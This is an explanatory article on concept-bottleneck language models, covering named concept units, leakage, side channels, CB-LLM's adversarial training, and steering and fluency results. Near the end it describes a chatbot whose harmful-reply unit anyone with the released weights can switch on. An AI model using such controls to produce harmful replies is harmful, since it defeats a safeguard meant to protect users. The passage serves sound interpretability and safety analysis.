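# Concept-Bottleneck Language Models: Generating and Steering Text Through Named Concept Units

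## What a concept bottleneck in a language model is

A concept-bottleneck language model generates text using a layer of units with human-readable names, such as "sport" or "legal contract", placed just before the step that predicts each word. Developers train each unit to be active when its concept is present in the text. A user can then see which concepts made a given word more likely, and can change what the model writes by setting a unit's value by hand. An ordinary language model doesn't allow this because its intermediate values have no names.

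The idea comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named it and gave it its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an approach from around 2009 that ordinary neural networks had since overtaken in accuracy. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) applied it to image generators in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*. In the same year, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built named units into Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, for *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, and Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did something similar for models that write protein sequences in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*. The most ambitious attempt is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has more than 33,000 named concepts and is described by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.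 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo co-wrote both 2024 papers led by Ismail and the Steerling report, so much of the evidence for these designs comes from the people who proposed them.

### From hidden state to next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Steerling-8B's vocabulary has 100,281 tokens. At each position in the text, the model uses dozens of layers to compute a hidden state, a vector $h$ of typically a few thousand numbers that summarises the token and its context. People can't interpret $h$ by looking at its numbers.

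What follows is much simpler. The output head is a table of weights $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token $y$, the model multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in row $y$ and adds up the products:

$$\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$$

This score is the token's logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a last formula (the softmax) turns the whole set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

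$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e$, about 2.7; adding 3 multiplies them by about 20. The program then draws a token according to the probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The protein models and Steerling-8B fill in masked positions instead of always writing at the end, but their last step has the same form.

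Because that last step is a plain weighted sum, it is the natural place for named units. If the vector that reaches the output head is a sum of named parts, each logit splits exactly into one contribution per part. The computation before this step stays as opaque as before. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they claim only to reliably identify which concepts contributed to an output, not to understand every neuron in the model.

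### The original bottleneck

Koh and colleagues begin with a radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee x-ray with the help of a model. She might want to know whether the model detected a bone spur, and what grade it would give if it had not. A standard network maps pixels straight to a grade, so she has no direct way to find out. Koh and colleagues' model has two stages. A network $g$ maps the input $x$ to a short list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a smaller function $f$ maps those values to the prediction, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The concept values are called a "bottleneck" because they are the only information about the x-ray that $f$ receives.

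Training needs examples that people have labelled twice, once with the answer and once with the concepts. It also needs two losses, a loss being a number that measures error and that training drives down:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{concept}}$$

The task loss measures how wrong the final prediction is, and the concept loss measures how far each unit is from its label. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss. Minimising the weighted sum over $f$ and $g$ together is what Koh and colleagues call joint training. Sequential training fits $g$ to the concept labels and then trains $f$ on $g$'s outputs. Independent training trains $f$ on the true concept labels, so $f$ doesn't see $g$'s estimates until the model is in use.

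They tested this on knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the birds, $f$ was a single linear layer; for the x-rays it was a small three-layer network, although later accounts tend to describe the original as linear throughout. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error was slightly lower than a standard network's, at 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, more than the standard network's 17.5%, and the independent version misclassified 24.0%.

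Intervention means overwriting a predicted concept value with the true one and letting the prediction update. On the x-ray task, correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when the team set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on that task, so that the concept labels hardly counted, feeding in the true values made the predictions slightly worse. The units had the same names, but the second stage had come to rely on something else in them. Accuracy before intervention also did not predict how well intervention would work. Replacing the three-layer network with a linear one left accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective, and the team did not know why.

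Koh and colleagues also tried training a normal network and looking for the concepts afterwards, instead of building in a bottleneck. They fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept off a network's internal numbers) to the standard model. It recovered the bird attributes with an error of 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe would not show whether the prediction depends on the information it finds.

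### Why generation needs a side channel

A list of 112 attributes provides much of the information needed to identify a bird, but no comparable list determines the next word of a sentence. The word after "the minister arrived in" depends on grammar, facts about the minister, the previous paragraph and the writer's habits. If the last token was half of a long name, the next one has to finish it. Sun and colleagues state that a layer of named units cannot capture everything that token prediction requires. One of their models has four named units, for world, sport, business and technology news, which are too few to hold the information needed to write a sentence.

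The usual remedy is a side channel, a second route to the output head that bypasses the named units. It may consist of unnamed units trained without labels, a residual (the part of the hidden state the named units don't account for), or both. Koh and colleagues considered such a route in 2020 for cases where the concept list is incomplete, and noted that it may also carry a named concept, so that changing the named unit no longer changes everything the model represents about that concept.

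In a language model this problem is severe. The token prediction loss is the same whether the information that a text is about sport reaches the output head through the "sport" unit or through the unnamed ones. The unnamed part is usually much larger, and the token loss doesn't stop the head from relying on it almost entirely. The "sport" unit might then detect sport perfectly, yet turning it up would have no effect on the output. Madsen and colleagues describe a version of this failure in which the residual dominates, so the split of each logit into concepts remains algebraically exact but explains almost nothing.

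*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* was the first of these papers to build in the side channel and train against the problem. Ismail and colleagues worked with images, where labelled concepts such as hair colour, eye colour and skin tone are not enough to specify a face. They represent each concept by two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. They pass the mixed vectors, along with an extra vector for everything unlabelled, to the rest of the generator. To steer the output, one replaces the predicted probability with the desired one.

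The training objective adds a third term to the two that Koh's team used:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{concept}} + \beta \, L_{\text{orth}}$$

The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the unnamed vector and each named one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising the loss pushes the unnamed vector towards a right angle with each named one.

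To test control, the team took generated images in which a classifier did not detect a given attribute, switched the attribute on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. For faces with eight attributes, their generative adversarial network, a common type of image model, succeeded 25.6% of the time, against 8.7% and 9.2% for two established methods that feed in the wanted attribute as an extra input. This is a clear improvement, but the model still fails about three times in four. Without the orthogonality loss, the success rate fell to 19.9%. Without the unnamed vector, it fell to 16.5%, and image quality became much worse. The usual measure of distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, rose to 44.1, compared with 8.2 to 9.3 for the intact face models. Control may have suffered because the classifier could not recognize attributes in such poor images.

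Even when the named and unnamed vectors are orthogonal, the unnamed one can still carry information about a named concept. Suppose the named vector is (1, 0) and the unnamed vector is (0, 1) when sport is present, and they are (−1, 0) and (0, −1) when it is absent. The two vectors are orthogonal in both cases, but you can still tell from the unnamed one whether sport is present. Ismail and colleagues, who use the same orthogonality loss in their protein paper, acknowledge that it "encourages, but does not guarantee" separation. Sun's team instead used adversarial training, which Koh's team had suggested as one option for the side channel.

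Ismail and colleagues tested their layer only on images, and listed extending it to text as an open problem because it was unclear what the concepts should be. They also needed a training set with concept labels. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to the expense of training a generator from scratch on labelled images, and in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* they propose adding the bottleneck to an existing generator.

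### Leakage

A named unit can also fail by encoding information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose such a unit settles at 0.9 in reports on men's matches and 0.6 in reports on women's. Both values indicate that sport is present, though the second slightly raises the concept loss. Now suppose the output head has a weight of −10 from this unit to the token "she". The unit contributes −9 to that logit in the men's reports and −6 in the women's, and the difference of 3 makes the odds of "she" about 20 times higher in the women's reports. This improves the prediction of real text, so training will favour it if $\lambda$ is small. A reader of the explanation sees only "sports: 0.9", with nothing about gender, and a user who turns the unit up to get more text about sport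 will get text about men's sport.

The arithmetic of the explanation is still correct in such a case, since the unit really did contribute −9. The name is what misleads.

The values between 0 and 1 make this leakage possible. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes hard concept labels, which a threshold has turned into yes or no, from soft ones, the raw probabilities, and attributes leakage to the soft kind. It explains that reducing an input to a few concept values projects it onto fewer dimensions, and that a projection preserves some of the original structure. It shows the effect in a toy task on handwritten digits with only two active concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, doubt that using hard labels throughout would prevent leakage, and suggest that it may always be an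 issue with either kind of label. They also show that making the units uncorrelated does not stop a single unit from encoding several concepts.

The "she" example shows why independent training helps. If the second stage learns only from true labels, which are 0 or 1, it never receives values such as 0.6 or 0.9 and cannot learn to use the difference between them. The protein models of Ismail and colleagues use independent training for this reason. An ordinary bottleneck requires only that the concept can be predicted from the unit, so the unit can also hold other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) later proposed changing this definition. Its "minimal" models also require that the unit's value can be predicted from the concept. A unit that meets both conditions can hold little extra information, such as gender.

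### What setting a unit does to the next token

Suppose now that the named units feed directly into a linear output head. Call the value of unit $i$ at the current position $a_i$, and let $w_i$ be its weight vector, a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The vector of all logits is then

$$\ell = \sum_i a_i w_i + r$$

where $r$ stands for everything that arrives through the side channel. If a user overwrites $a_i$ with a chosen value $s$, the other terms stay as they are and the new logits are

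$$\ell' = \ell + (s - a_i)\, w_i$$

An intervention therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, $w_i$, to the logits. In Steerling-8B, each concept has a learned vector the same length as the hidden state, and $w_i$ is the result of applying the output head to that vector, so the same algebra holds. If the user holds the unit at $s$ for the whole text, it contributes $s\,w_i$ at every position, regardless of the preceding words. This removes the unit's normal variation with context, where it might be strongly active in the middle of a match report and barely active in a sentence about the weather.

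A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the consequences. The numbers are invented, except that 100 is the value at which Sun and colleagues hold a unit they want to switch on, with the other named units at 0. Raise "sport" from 0 to 100:

| Token | Logit before | Weight from "sport" | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
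| vote | 1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| the | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The weights are tiny, but multiplied by 100 they raise the logit of "goal" by 3 and lower the logit of "vote" by 1. "The" loses most of its probability even though its logit doesn't change.

Fluency suffers in that last line. The unsteered model preferred "the" at this position, presumably because the sentence called for an article, but the steered model will write "goal" nearly three times in four. The same push of 3 applies after "she scored a", where it helps, and after "she scored a goal", where it makes "goal" likelier again. The text stays grammatical only if the rest of the model gives the right word a large enough lead. If "the" had been at 9 instead of 3, the push would have left "goal" below 1%. But even with "the" at 9, "goal" reaches 12% when the unit is held at 200 and 73% at 300. Steering strong enough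 to guarantee the topic in every text will eventually force topic words into positions where only another kind of word fits.

For the same reason, it matters whether the chosen value is one that the unit takes in ordinary use. When Koh's team intervened on bird attributes, they set each unit's raw score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in the training data. Madsen and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation similarly requires edits to a concept to stay within ranges that occurred in training.

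Setting a unit changes the logits directly and also affects later text indirectly. The unit sits after the hidden state, so setting it doesn't change the hidden state at that position. But once the unit has helped the model choose "goal", the model computes every later hidden state from a text that contains that word. Those states favour football words where they fit, through both the side channel and the named units. This indirect effect is probably much of the reason steered text reads like a sports report rather than ordinary prose with "goal" scattered through it. It can also do damage, because the model continues from whatever it has written, including "goal goal". Steerling-8B also adds the concept's vector to earlier layers, which brings the concept into the hidden state before a related word appears.

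### What perplexity measures

To put a number on lost fluency, most of these papers use perplexity. Take a text of $N$ tokens, look up the probability that a model gave to each token when it came, and compute

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i)\Big)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given its context. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would score 10, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that guesses evenly scores the size of its vocabulary.

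In the three-token example, the unsteered model's own text at this position has an average perplexity of about 1.9, measured by the unsteered model itself. By the same measure, the steered model's text has an average perplexity of about 5.5, because it often contains "goal" where the unsteered model predicts an article.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Ismail and colleagues compute their protein models' perplexity on 10,000 real antibody sequences to measure how well each model has learned to predict them. Sun and colleagues have a separate copy of Llama 3 score the text their model generates, which measures how predictable the output is to another model. They report that disfluent text can reach a perplexity of about 500, so they treat small differences as unimportant. The second use is the relevant one for steering, but it has two weaknesses. Good prose on an unexpected subject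 scores worse than good prose on a common one, and repetitive text scores well because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

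## CB-LLM: Llama 3 with a few named concept neurons

Sun and colleagues call their model CB-LLM, short for concept bottleneck large language model. Their paper also uses the name for a text classifier, but the generator is the part relevant to steering. The generator has between two and fourteen named units, depending on the training data, so it is possible to follow every part of it. Sun's team also trained a version without the step that keeps concepts out of the side channel. Comparing the two versions shows how much control depends on that step.

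### Two layers in parallel

The generator starts from Llama3-8B, a version of Llama 3 with about eight billion parameters. At each position that network computes a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers, and in the ordinary model the output head turns $h$ directly into logits. CB-LLM instead sends $h$ through two layers in parallel. The named layer turns it into $k$ numbers, one for each concept, and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. The unnamed layer turns the same $h$ into a separate list of numbers $u$, which have no labels. The model joins the two lists end to end, and a new output head computes the logits from the joined list:

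$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i w_i + V u$$

As before, $a_i$ and $w_i$ are the value and weight vector of named unit $i$, and $V$ holds the weights of the unnamed units. Llama's hidden state reaches the head only through the named and unnamed units, so $Vu$ is the entire side channel.

Sun's team added ReLU to avoid an ambiguity. Without it, a negative value on a "sport" unit could mean either that the text isn't about sport or that it expresses some opposite of sport. With ReLU, 0 is the only value that represents a concept's absence. ReLU also limits the effect of switching a concept off, because setting a unit to 0 removes only that unit's contribution to the logits. If the unnamed units make football words more likely, they will still do so.

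The new head must be trained along with the two layers because it takes a different input from Llama's original head. Training also adjusts Llama itself. A folder name in *cbllm-generation*, cesun's official release of the trained models, suggests that this is done with LoRA, a method that leaves a network's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. According to Sun's team, the whole process takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data.

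### The five losses

Each training text has one label. In AGnews, a collection of news stories, the labels are world, sport, business and technology. The total loss adds five terms:

$$L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + \lambda R(W)$$

The concept loss $L_c$ trains the named units. A softmax turns their values into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label $c$:

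$$L_c = -\log \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The softmax makes the units compete, so if the "business" unit rises, the probability of "sport" falls, even when the story is about the sale of a football club and belongs under both. This mainly suits data in which every text has exactly one label.

The token loss $L_t$ is the standard loss for training a language model, the average negative log probability of each token given the ones before it:

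$$L_t = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Its exponential is the model's perplexity on the training text. Without this term, the named units would learn to label text, but the model wouldn't learn to write in the style of the dataset.

The penalty $R(W)$ applies only to the weights $W$ that connect named units to tokens. Sun's team uses the elastic net, which combines the sum of the absolute weights with the sum of their squares:

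$$R(W) = \alpha \sum |w| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum w^2$$

The penalty's absolute-value term pushes weak weights to exactly 0, and its squared term limits large ones. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so four named units have about half a million weights, too many for a person to read. A penalised unit has nonzero weights on fewer tokens, which makes its explanation easier to read. The penalty should also protect fluency, because a unit with zero weight on "the" doesn't change the logit of "the", however high someone sets the unit.

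An appendix shows the ten tokens with the strongest weights for each unit in the models trained on AGnews and on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, leaving out tokens that Sun's team considered not meaningful. The team describes the tokens shown as closely related to the concepts. But turning a unit up also raises the logits of any omitted tokens with strong weights, so the appendix is a better guide to what a unit means to a reader than to everything the unit will do.

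The penalty also affects how large the units' values become. Doubling a unit's value and halving its weights leaves every logit unchanged but lowers the penalty, so training favours large values with small weights. The concept loss sets no upper limit either. With four concepts, a value of 5.7 for the correct unit and 0 for the others already puts 99% of the probability on the right label, but higher values reduce the loss a little further. This matters because Sun's team steers by setting a unit to 100. Whether 100 is far outside a unit's ordinary range depends on how large the values became during training, which one would have to measure on the trained model.

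### Removing the concept from the unnamed layer

The remaining terms, $L_e$ and $L_d$, are meant to keep the concepts out of the side channel. Sun's team uses adversarial training, in which one component learns to extract information while another learns to remove it. The extracting component is a linear classifier $g$, which computes a weighted sum of the unnamed units for each concept. It is used only during training.

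Take an AGnews story about cricket, with invented numbers:

1. Llama computes $h$, and the unnamed layer turns it into $u$.
2. The classifier computes four scores from $u$, and a softmax turns them into a guess $q$. Say the guess is 10% world, 70% sport, 12% business and 8% technology.
3. The detection loss is $L_d = -\log q_c$, the negative log of the probability on the correct label, here 0.36. It changes the classifier's weights so that next time the classifier gives sport more than 70%.
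4. The negative entropy loss is $L_e = \sum_j q_j \log q_j$, here −0.94. It reaches its minimum of −1.39 when all four probabilities are 25%. It changes the unnamed layer, and Llama beneath it, so that next time the guess is closer to uniform.

These updates have to act on different parts of the model. If the negative entropy loss could also change the classifier, the classifier would soon predict 25% for every topic, and the unnamed layer could keep all its topic information. When the updates are separate, the classifier learns to detect whatever label information remains, and the unnamed layer is then trained to remove it. Training has worked when the best classifier of this kind can't beat a uniform guess.

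The uniform target is also better than the more obvious target of making the classifier wrong. If there are two labels and the classifier is always wrong, the unnamed units still contain the label, because reversing the classifier's guess recovers it.

The token loss still rewards the model for predicting "wicket" in cricket stories, which is easier with information about the topic. Once a weighted sum can no longer extract the topic from the unnamed units, the named units are the simplest source left. Training then gives the named units weights large enough to change the output, which makes them useful as controls.

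This requirement is stricter than the orthogonality loss of Ismail's team. In the earlier example, the unnamed vector was (0, 1) when sport was present and (0, −1) when it was absent, which satisfied the orthogonality loss perfectly. But a linear classifier could determine whether sport was present from the second number alone, so CB-LLM's training would remove the pattern.

A linear classifier can also miss information about a concept. For example, two unnamed units could be both 1 or both −1 in sport stories, equally often, and have opposite signs, (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often in all other stories. Each unit then averages 0 in both kinds of story, and no weighted sum of the two does better than guessing. But their product is always 1 for sport and −1 otherwise, so a classifier that could multiply them would never make a mistake. The output head is also linear, but the softmax after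 it isn't, so the model can still use this pattern. If both units have a weight of 2 on the token "goal", its logit changes by +4 or −4 in sport stories and by 0 elsewhere. The odds of "goal" become about 55 times higher in half of the sport stories and fall by the same factor in the other half. Because "goal" was rare to begin with, the gains far outweigh the losses, and the word becomes much more common in sport stories overall.

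That example is artificial, and nothing suggests that CB-LLM learned exactly this. It shows only that a linear adversary can't guarantee that the side channel is free of concept information. One could check directly by freezing the finished model, training a new, more powerful classifier on the unnamed units, and comparing its accuracy with chance. Sun's team checks the side channel indirectly, by measuring whether the named units control the text.

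### Detection and steering

They use four datasets and take each dataset's own labels as the concepts. SST2 contains short phrases from film reviews and Yelp contains customer reviews, both labeled positive or negative. AGnews has four topics, and DBpedia has fourteen kinds of entry, including companies, athletes, villages, plants and albums. Sun's team trains on 100,000 texts from each dataset except SST2, which is smaller. They note that software could label the texts instead, by comparing a numerical representation of each text with one of each concept's name. They do this for the classifier in the same paper, with hundreds of concepts, but all the generator's results use dataset labels.

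One test measures how accurately the units detect concepts. The detected concept is the one whose unit has the highest value, and accuracy is the share of texts in which it matches the label. The paper also shows how the values change within a text. In a review containing the phrase "zero complaints", the reading is neutral after "zero" and strongly positive after "complaints". In another review, it becomes strongly negative at the word "terrible".

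The steering test uses no prompt. Sun's team holds the unit for the target concept at 100 and the other named units at 0 while the model writes 100 tokens, and repeats this several times for each concept. A separate classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa and fine-tuned for the same task, then assigns each text to a concept. The steerability score is the share of texts it assigns to the target concept.

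The score should be compared with chance, which is one divided by the number of concepts when the test targets each concept equally often. Suppose the AGnews units had no effect and the model always wrote about politics. The judge would label every text "world", which is the target a quarter of the time, so the score would be 0.25. Any other fixed mix of topics would give the same score.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
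|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Detection accuracy, full CB-LLM | 0.9638 | 0.9855 | 0.9439 | 0.9924 |
| Detection accuracy, no adversarial training | 0.9676 | 0.9830 | 0.9418 | 0.9934 |
| Detection accuracy, Llama 3 fine-tuned as a classifier | 0.9692 | 0.9851 | 0.9493 | 0.9919 |
| Steerability by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Steerability, no adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
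| Steerability, full CB-LLM | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The concept units detect concepts nearly as accurately as an ordinary fine-tuned classifier; the largest gap is about half a percentage point. Detection is just as good without adversarial training. On DBpedia, the model trained without it is slightly more accurate than the full model (0.9934 against 0.9924), but setting its units succeeds in only 21% of texts. This is the side-channel failure described earlier, and it cannot be seen from detection accuracy alone.

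Sun's team describes steerability without adversarial training as close to random. That is fair for SST2, where the score is 0.57 and chance is 0.5, but exaggerated for the other datasets. The AGnews score of 0.52 is twice chance, the DBpedia score of 0.21 is about three times chance, and the Yelp score of 0.69 is 38% of the way from chance to perfect control. So the units had some influence even when nothing protected them from the side channel. The team's broader claim, that adversarial training is essential for control, is much better supported. Adversarial training raises the score by 0.25 to 0.55, with the largest gain on DBpedia, which has the most concepts.

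Even with the unit held at 100 throughout, the full model misses the target in 18% of SST2 texts and 24% of DBpedia texts. The judge's mistakes probably explain only a small part of this. In the other half of the paper, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier labels 94.6% of SST2 texts and 99.2% of DBpedia texts correctly, although it might do worse on generated text. SST2's very short phrases may also contribute, because writing 100 tokens in that style means writing several phrases in a row, and one negative phrase among positive ones can change the judge's decision.

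Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, ran the original script on the released Yelp model and got 0.950, matching the published score. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show how much the score would vary if the model were trained again.

Bing and Shao also found a weakness in the judge used in the CB-LLM tests. They built their own concept-based generator on the same Llama 3 model and tried several ways of choosing its control values. One of these produced badly broken text, with a perplexity of 432 against 17 for a working method. The judge still gave this text a steerability score of 0.916, close to CB-LLM's 0.950, while a different sentiment classifier gave it 0.500, which is chance level.

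Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the judge, which they think labels degraded text as positive by default, but their own breakdown doesn't fit that explanation. A judge that called everything positive would agree with all the positive targets and none of the negative ones, for a score of 0.5. This judge agreed with 100% of the positive targets and 83% of the negative ones, so the broken text must have differed between the two in some way the judge could detect, perhaps in stray words of praise or complaint. A steerability score can be high even when the text is unreadable, so it means little without a measure of fluency on the same texts.

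### How much fluency the layer costs

Sun's team measures fluency by using the original Llama 3, without fine-tuning, to compute the perplexity of text that each model writes without a prompt. They describe CB-LLM's perplexity as "similar" to that of an ordinary Llama 3 fine-tuned on the same data, and they say on their project page that the added control does not reduce quality.

| Perplexity of generated text | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
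|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |
| CB-LLM, no adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| Full CB-LLM | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |

On DBpedia, the full CB-LLM has slightly lower perplexity than the ordinary model. On the other datasets its perplexity is higher, by 37% on SST2, 46% on AGnews and 97% on Yelp. Doubling the perplexity means that the scoring model assigned each token half the probability on average, so calling a gap that large "similar" would need further argument.

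As mentioned earlier, Sun's team argues that disfluent text reaches a perplexity of about 500. That shows that text scoring 13.03 hasn't collapsed into nonsense, but not that it's as good as text scoring 6.62, because text can get noticeably clumsier or stranger long before it becomes gibberish. For SST2, 116 is already some way towards 500, although the ordinary model's 84.70 suggests that much of this comes from the dataset itself. SST2's phrases are in lower case, with spaces before the punctuation, so a model trained mostly on normal prose will give them a high perplexity even when they're well written.

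The SST2 results also show that a lower perplexity can be misleading. The version without adversarial training scores 59.19, well below the ordinary model's 84.70. An extra layer and an extra loss are unlikely to have made Llama 3 better at writing film reviews. More likely, that version wrote text that was plainer, more repetitive or less like SST2, any of which would lower perplexity.

Without adversarial training (the middle row), perplexity on Yelp already rises from 6.62 to 12.39, and adversarial training adds only 0.64. AGnews has the same pattern. Most of the rise on these two datasets must come from what both versions of CB-LLM share, which includes the named layer, the concept loss, the penalty on its weights and the newly fitted output head. The comparison can't separate their effects. On SST2, the full model's perplexity is almost twice that of the version without adversarial training,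 so adversarial training does seem to raise perplexity substantially there.

Sun's team repeated the experiment with two other openly available models, Llama 2 13B from Meta and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, and put the results in an appendix:

| | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, CB-LLM steerability | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, CB-LLM perplexity | 78.86 | 17.05 | 30.61 | 45.72 |
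| Llama 2 13B, ordinary perplexity | 31.29 | 11.56 | 22.99 | 29.04 |
| Mistral 7B, CB-LLM steerability | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, CB-LLM perplexity | 55.25 | 14.81 | 23.22 | 14.93 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary perplexity | 32.70 | 8.86 | 21.78 | 25.19 |

Control carries over fairly well to the other base models, though the AGnews score drops to 0.62 with Mistral. The perplexity gaps also carry over, but they vary in size. With Llama 2, CB-LLM's text has higher perplexity on all four datasets, and on SST2 it is two and a half times as high. Across the three base models, CB-LLM has higher perplexity in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions are on DBpedia. "Similar" is therefore a less fair summary than saying that the concept layer usually reduces fluency, commonly raising perplexity by between a third and 100%, while the text stays coherent.

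Even that summary may not apply to steered text. The paper says that the models wrote these sentences without a prompt, but not whether any unit was set to 100. If the units were free to vary, the figures measure any damage from adding a concept layer, but not from steering with it. Unsteered text would be the natural comparison, since the ordinary fine-tuned model has no units to set. But steering is likely to damage the text, because a fixed value pushes the same words at every position whether or not they fit.

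The low scores are also ambiguous, because repetitive text tends to get low perplexity. Mistral's CB-LLM scores 14.93 on DBpedia, against 25.19 for the ordinary version. This could mean that the CB-LLM writes cleaner encyclopedia entries, or that it writes the same entry over and over. Counting distinct word pairs would help to separate these cases, but a high count doesn't guarantee good text. Bing and Shao found that their broken text had the highest count of all, because random strings of words rarely repeat. They also had a chatbot, Claude Opus 4.7, sort sixty generated texts into fluent, degraded and nonsensical. It rated none of the twenty texts from the failed method fluent. Eleven of them were grammatical but off the subject, so a grammar check alone would have passed them.

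### A chatbot with four units

Sun's team also built a small chatbot to show how the design might help with safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on two collections of conversations, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat, and gave the model four named units. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is harmless or harmful. In their example, the harmful-request unit responds strongly to words such as "kill" and "people".

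The chatbot classified requests with an accuracy of 0.9996 on held-out data. That is unusually high for a task on which people often disagree, and the choice of data may explain some of it. If most of the harmful requests came from one collection and most of the harmless ones from the other, a unit could score well by recognising the style of a collection. The test also used ordinary requests, so it gives little evidence of how well the chatbot detects harmful requests that users disguise.

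Setting the reply units produced the chosen kind of reply 91.37% of the time and failed about one time in twelve. That's a good result for a topic control, but for a safety control it depends heavily on which replies fail. If the operator asks for harmless replies and one in twelve is harmful, the control isn't reliable enough to use alone. If most of the failures are harmless replies when the tester asked for harmful ones, the figure is much less worrying. The score combines both kinds of failure.

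The design doesn't automatically connect detection to the reply. Someone has to set the reply units, or write a rule that sets them whenever the harmful-request unit is high. Such a rule would be easy to write and inspect, which is an advantage over a model whose refusals depend on millions of unlabelled weights.

Anyone who can set the harmless-reply unit can just as easily set the harmful one. Sun and colleagues demonstrate this in their conference slides, noting that they don't want models to produce harmful content and include the example only to show how easily one can control them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the units and give users no access to them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can set the units, which are clearly labelled. The chatbot had to learn both kinds of reply for the units to select between them, so the model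 has the ability to write harmful replies even when the harmful unit is at 0.

### One label at a time

In all of CB-LLM's steering results, one concept is chosen from a few alternatives and applied to the whole text. A story is about sport or business, and a review is positive or negative throughout. The units' values can change from word to word when the model reads a text, as in the "zero complaints" example, but they stay fixed in the steering test. Nobody has shown that a user could get this model to write a positive first paragraph and a critical second one, or to combine two topics. Combining topics is doubtful because the concept loss trains the units on the assumption that only one concept is right.

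Bing and Shao extend the approach to several attributes at once. Each attribute has its own group of 32 numbers instead of a single unit, and these numbers adjust the hidden states in every layer rather than only adding to the logits at the end. They test the model on restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the author's gender as labeled in the dataset, cuisine, and tense. These attributes form 40 combinations, and the model has to write reviews for combinations missing from its training data.

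Most of their paper is about how to choose the control values, which bears on CB-LLM's value of 100. Their failed method searches for values that make the model's internal classifier as confident as possible, but those values lie far from anything that occurred in training. Using a standard measure that accounts for how much each number normally varies, their distance is 3.3 to 3.7, compared with about 1 for a typical training text. Accuracy on the four attributes fell to 42.5%, about chance, while the usual training measures showed no problem. The method that works uses the average values of training texts with the wanted labels. On Yelp, with one attribute, it scored 0.964 with the CB-LLM judge, slightly above CB-LLM's 0.950.

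This looks like a warning against values such as 100, yet CB-LLM does well on Yelp with that value, probably because its control enters the model at a different point. In Bing and Shao's smaller Llama model, the extreme values disturbed the hidden state at every layer, and the disturbance grew from about 3 times the size of the hidden state in the first layer to 85 times in the last. CB-LLM's unit acts only once, after the last layer, so an extreme value there distorts the choice of a word but not the computation of the hidden state. Even so, setting the unit to its average value in training texts on the target topic would be an obvious experiment, and it might give the same control with less damage to the prose.

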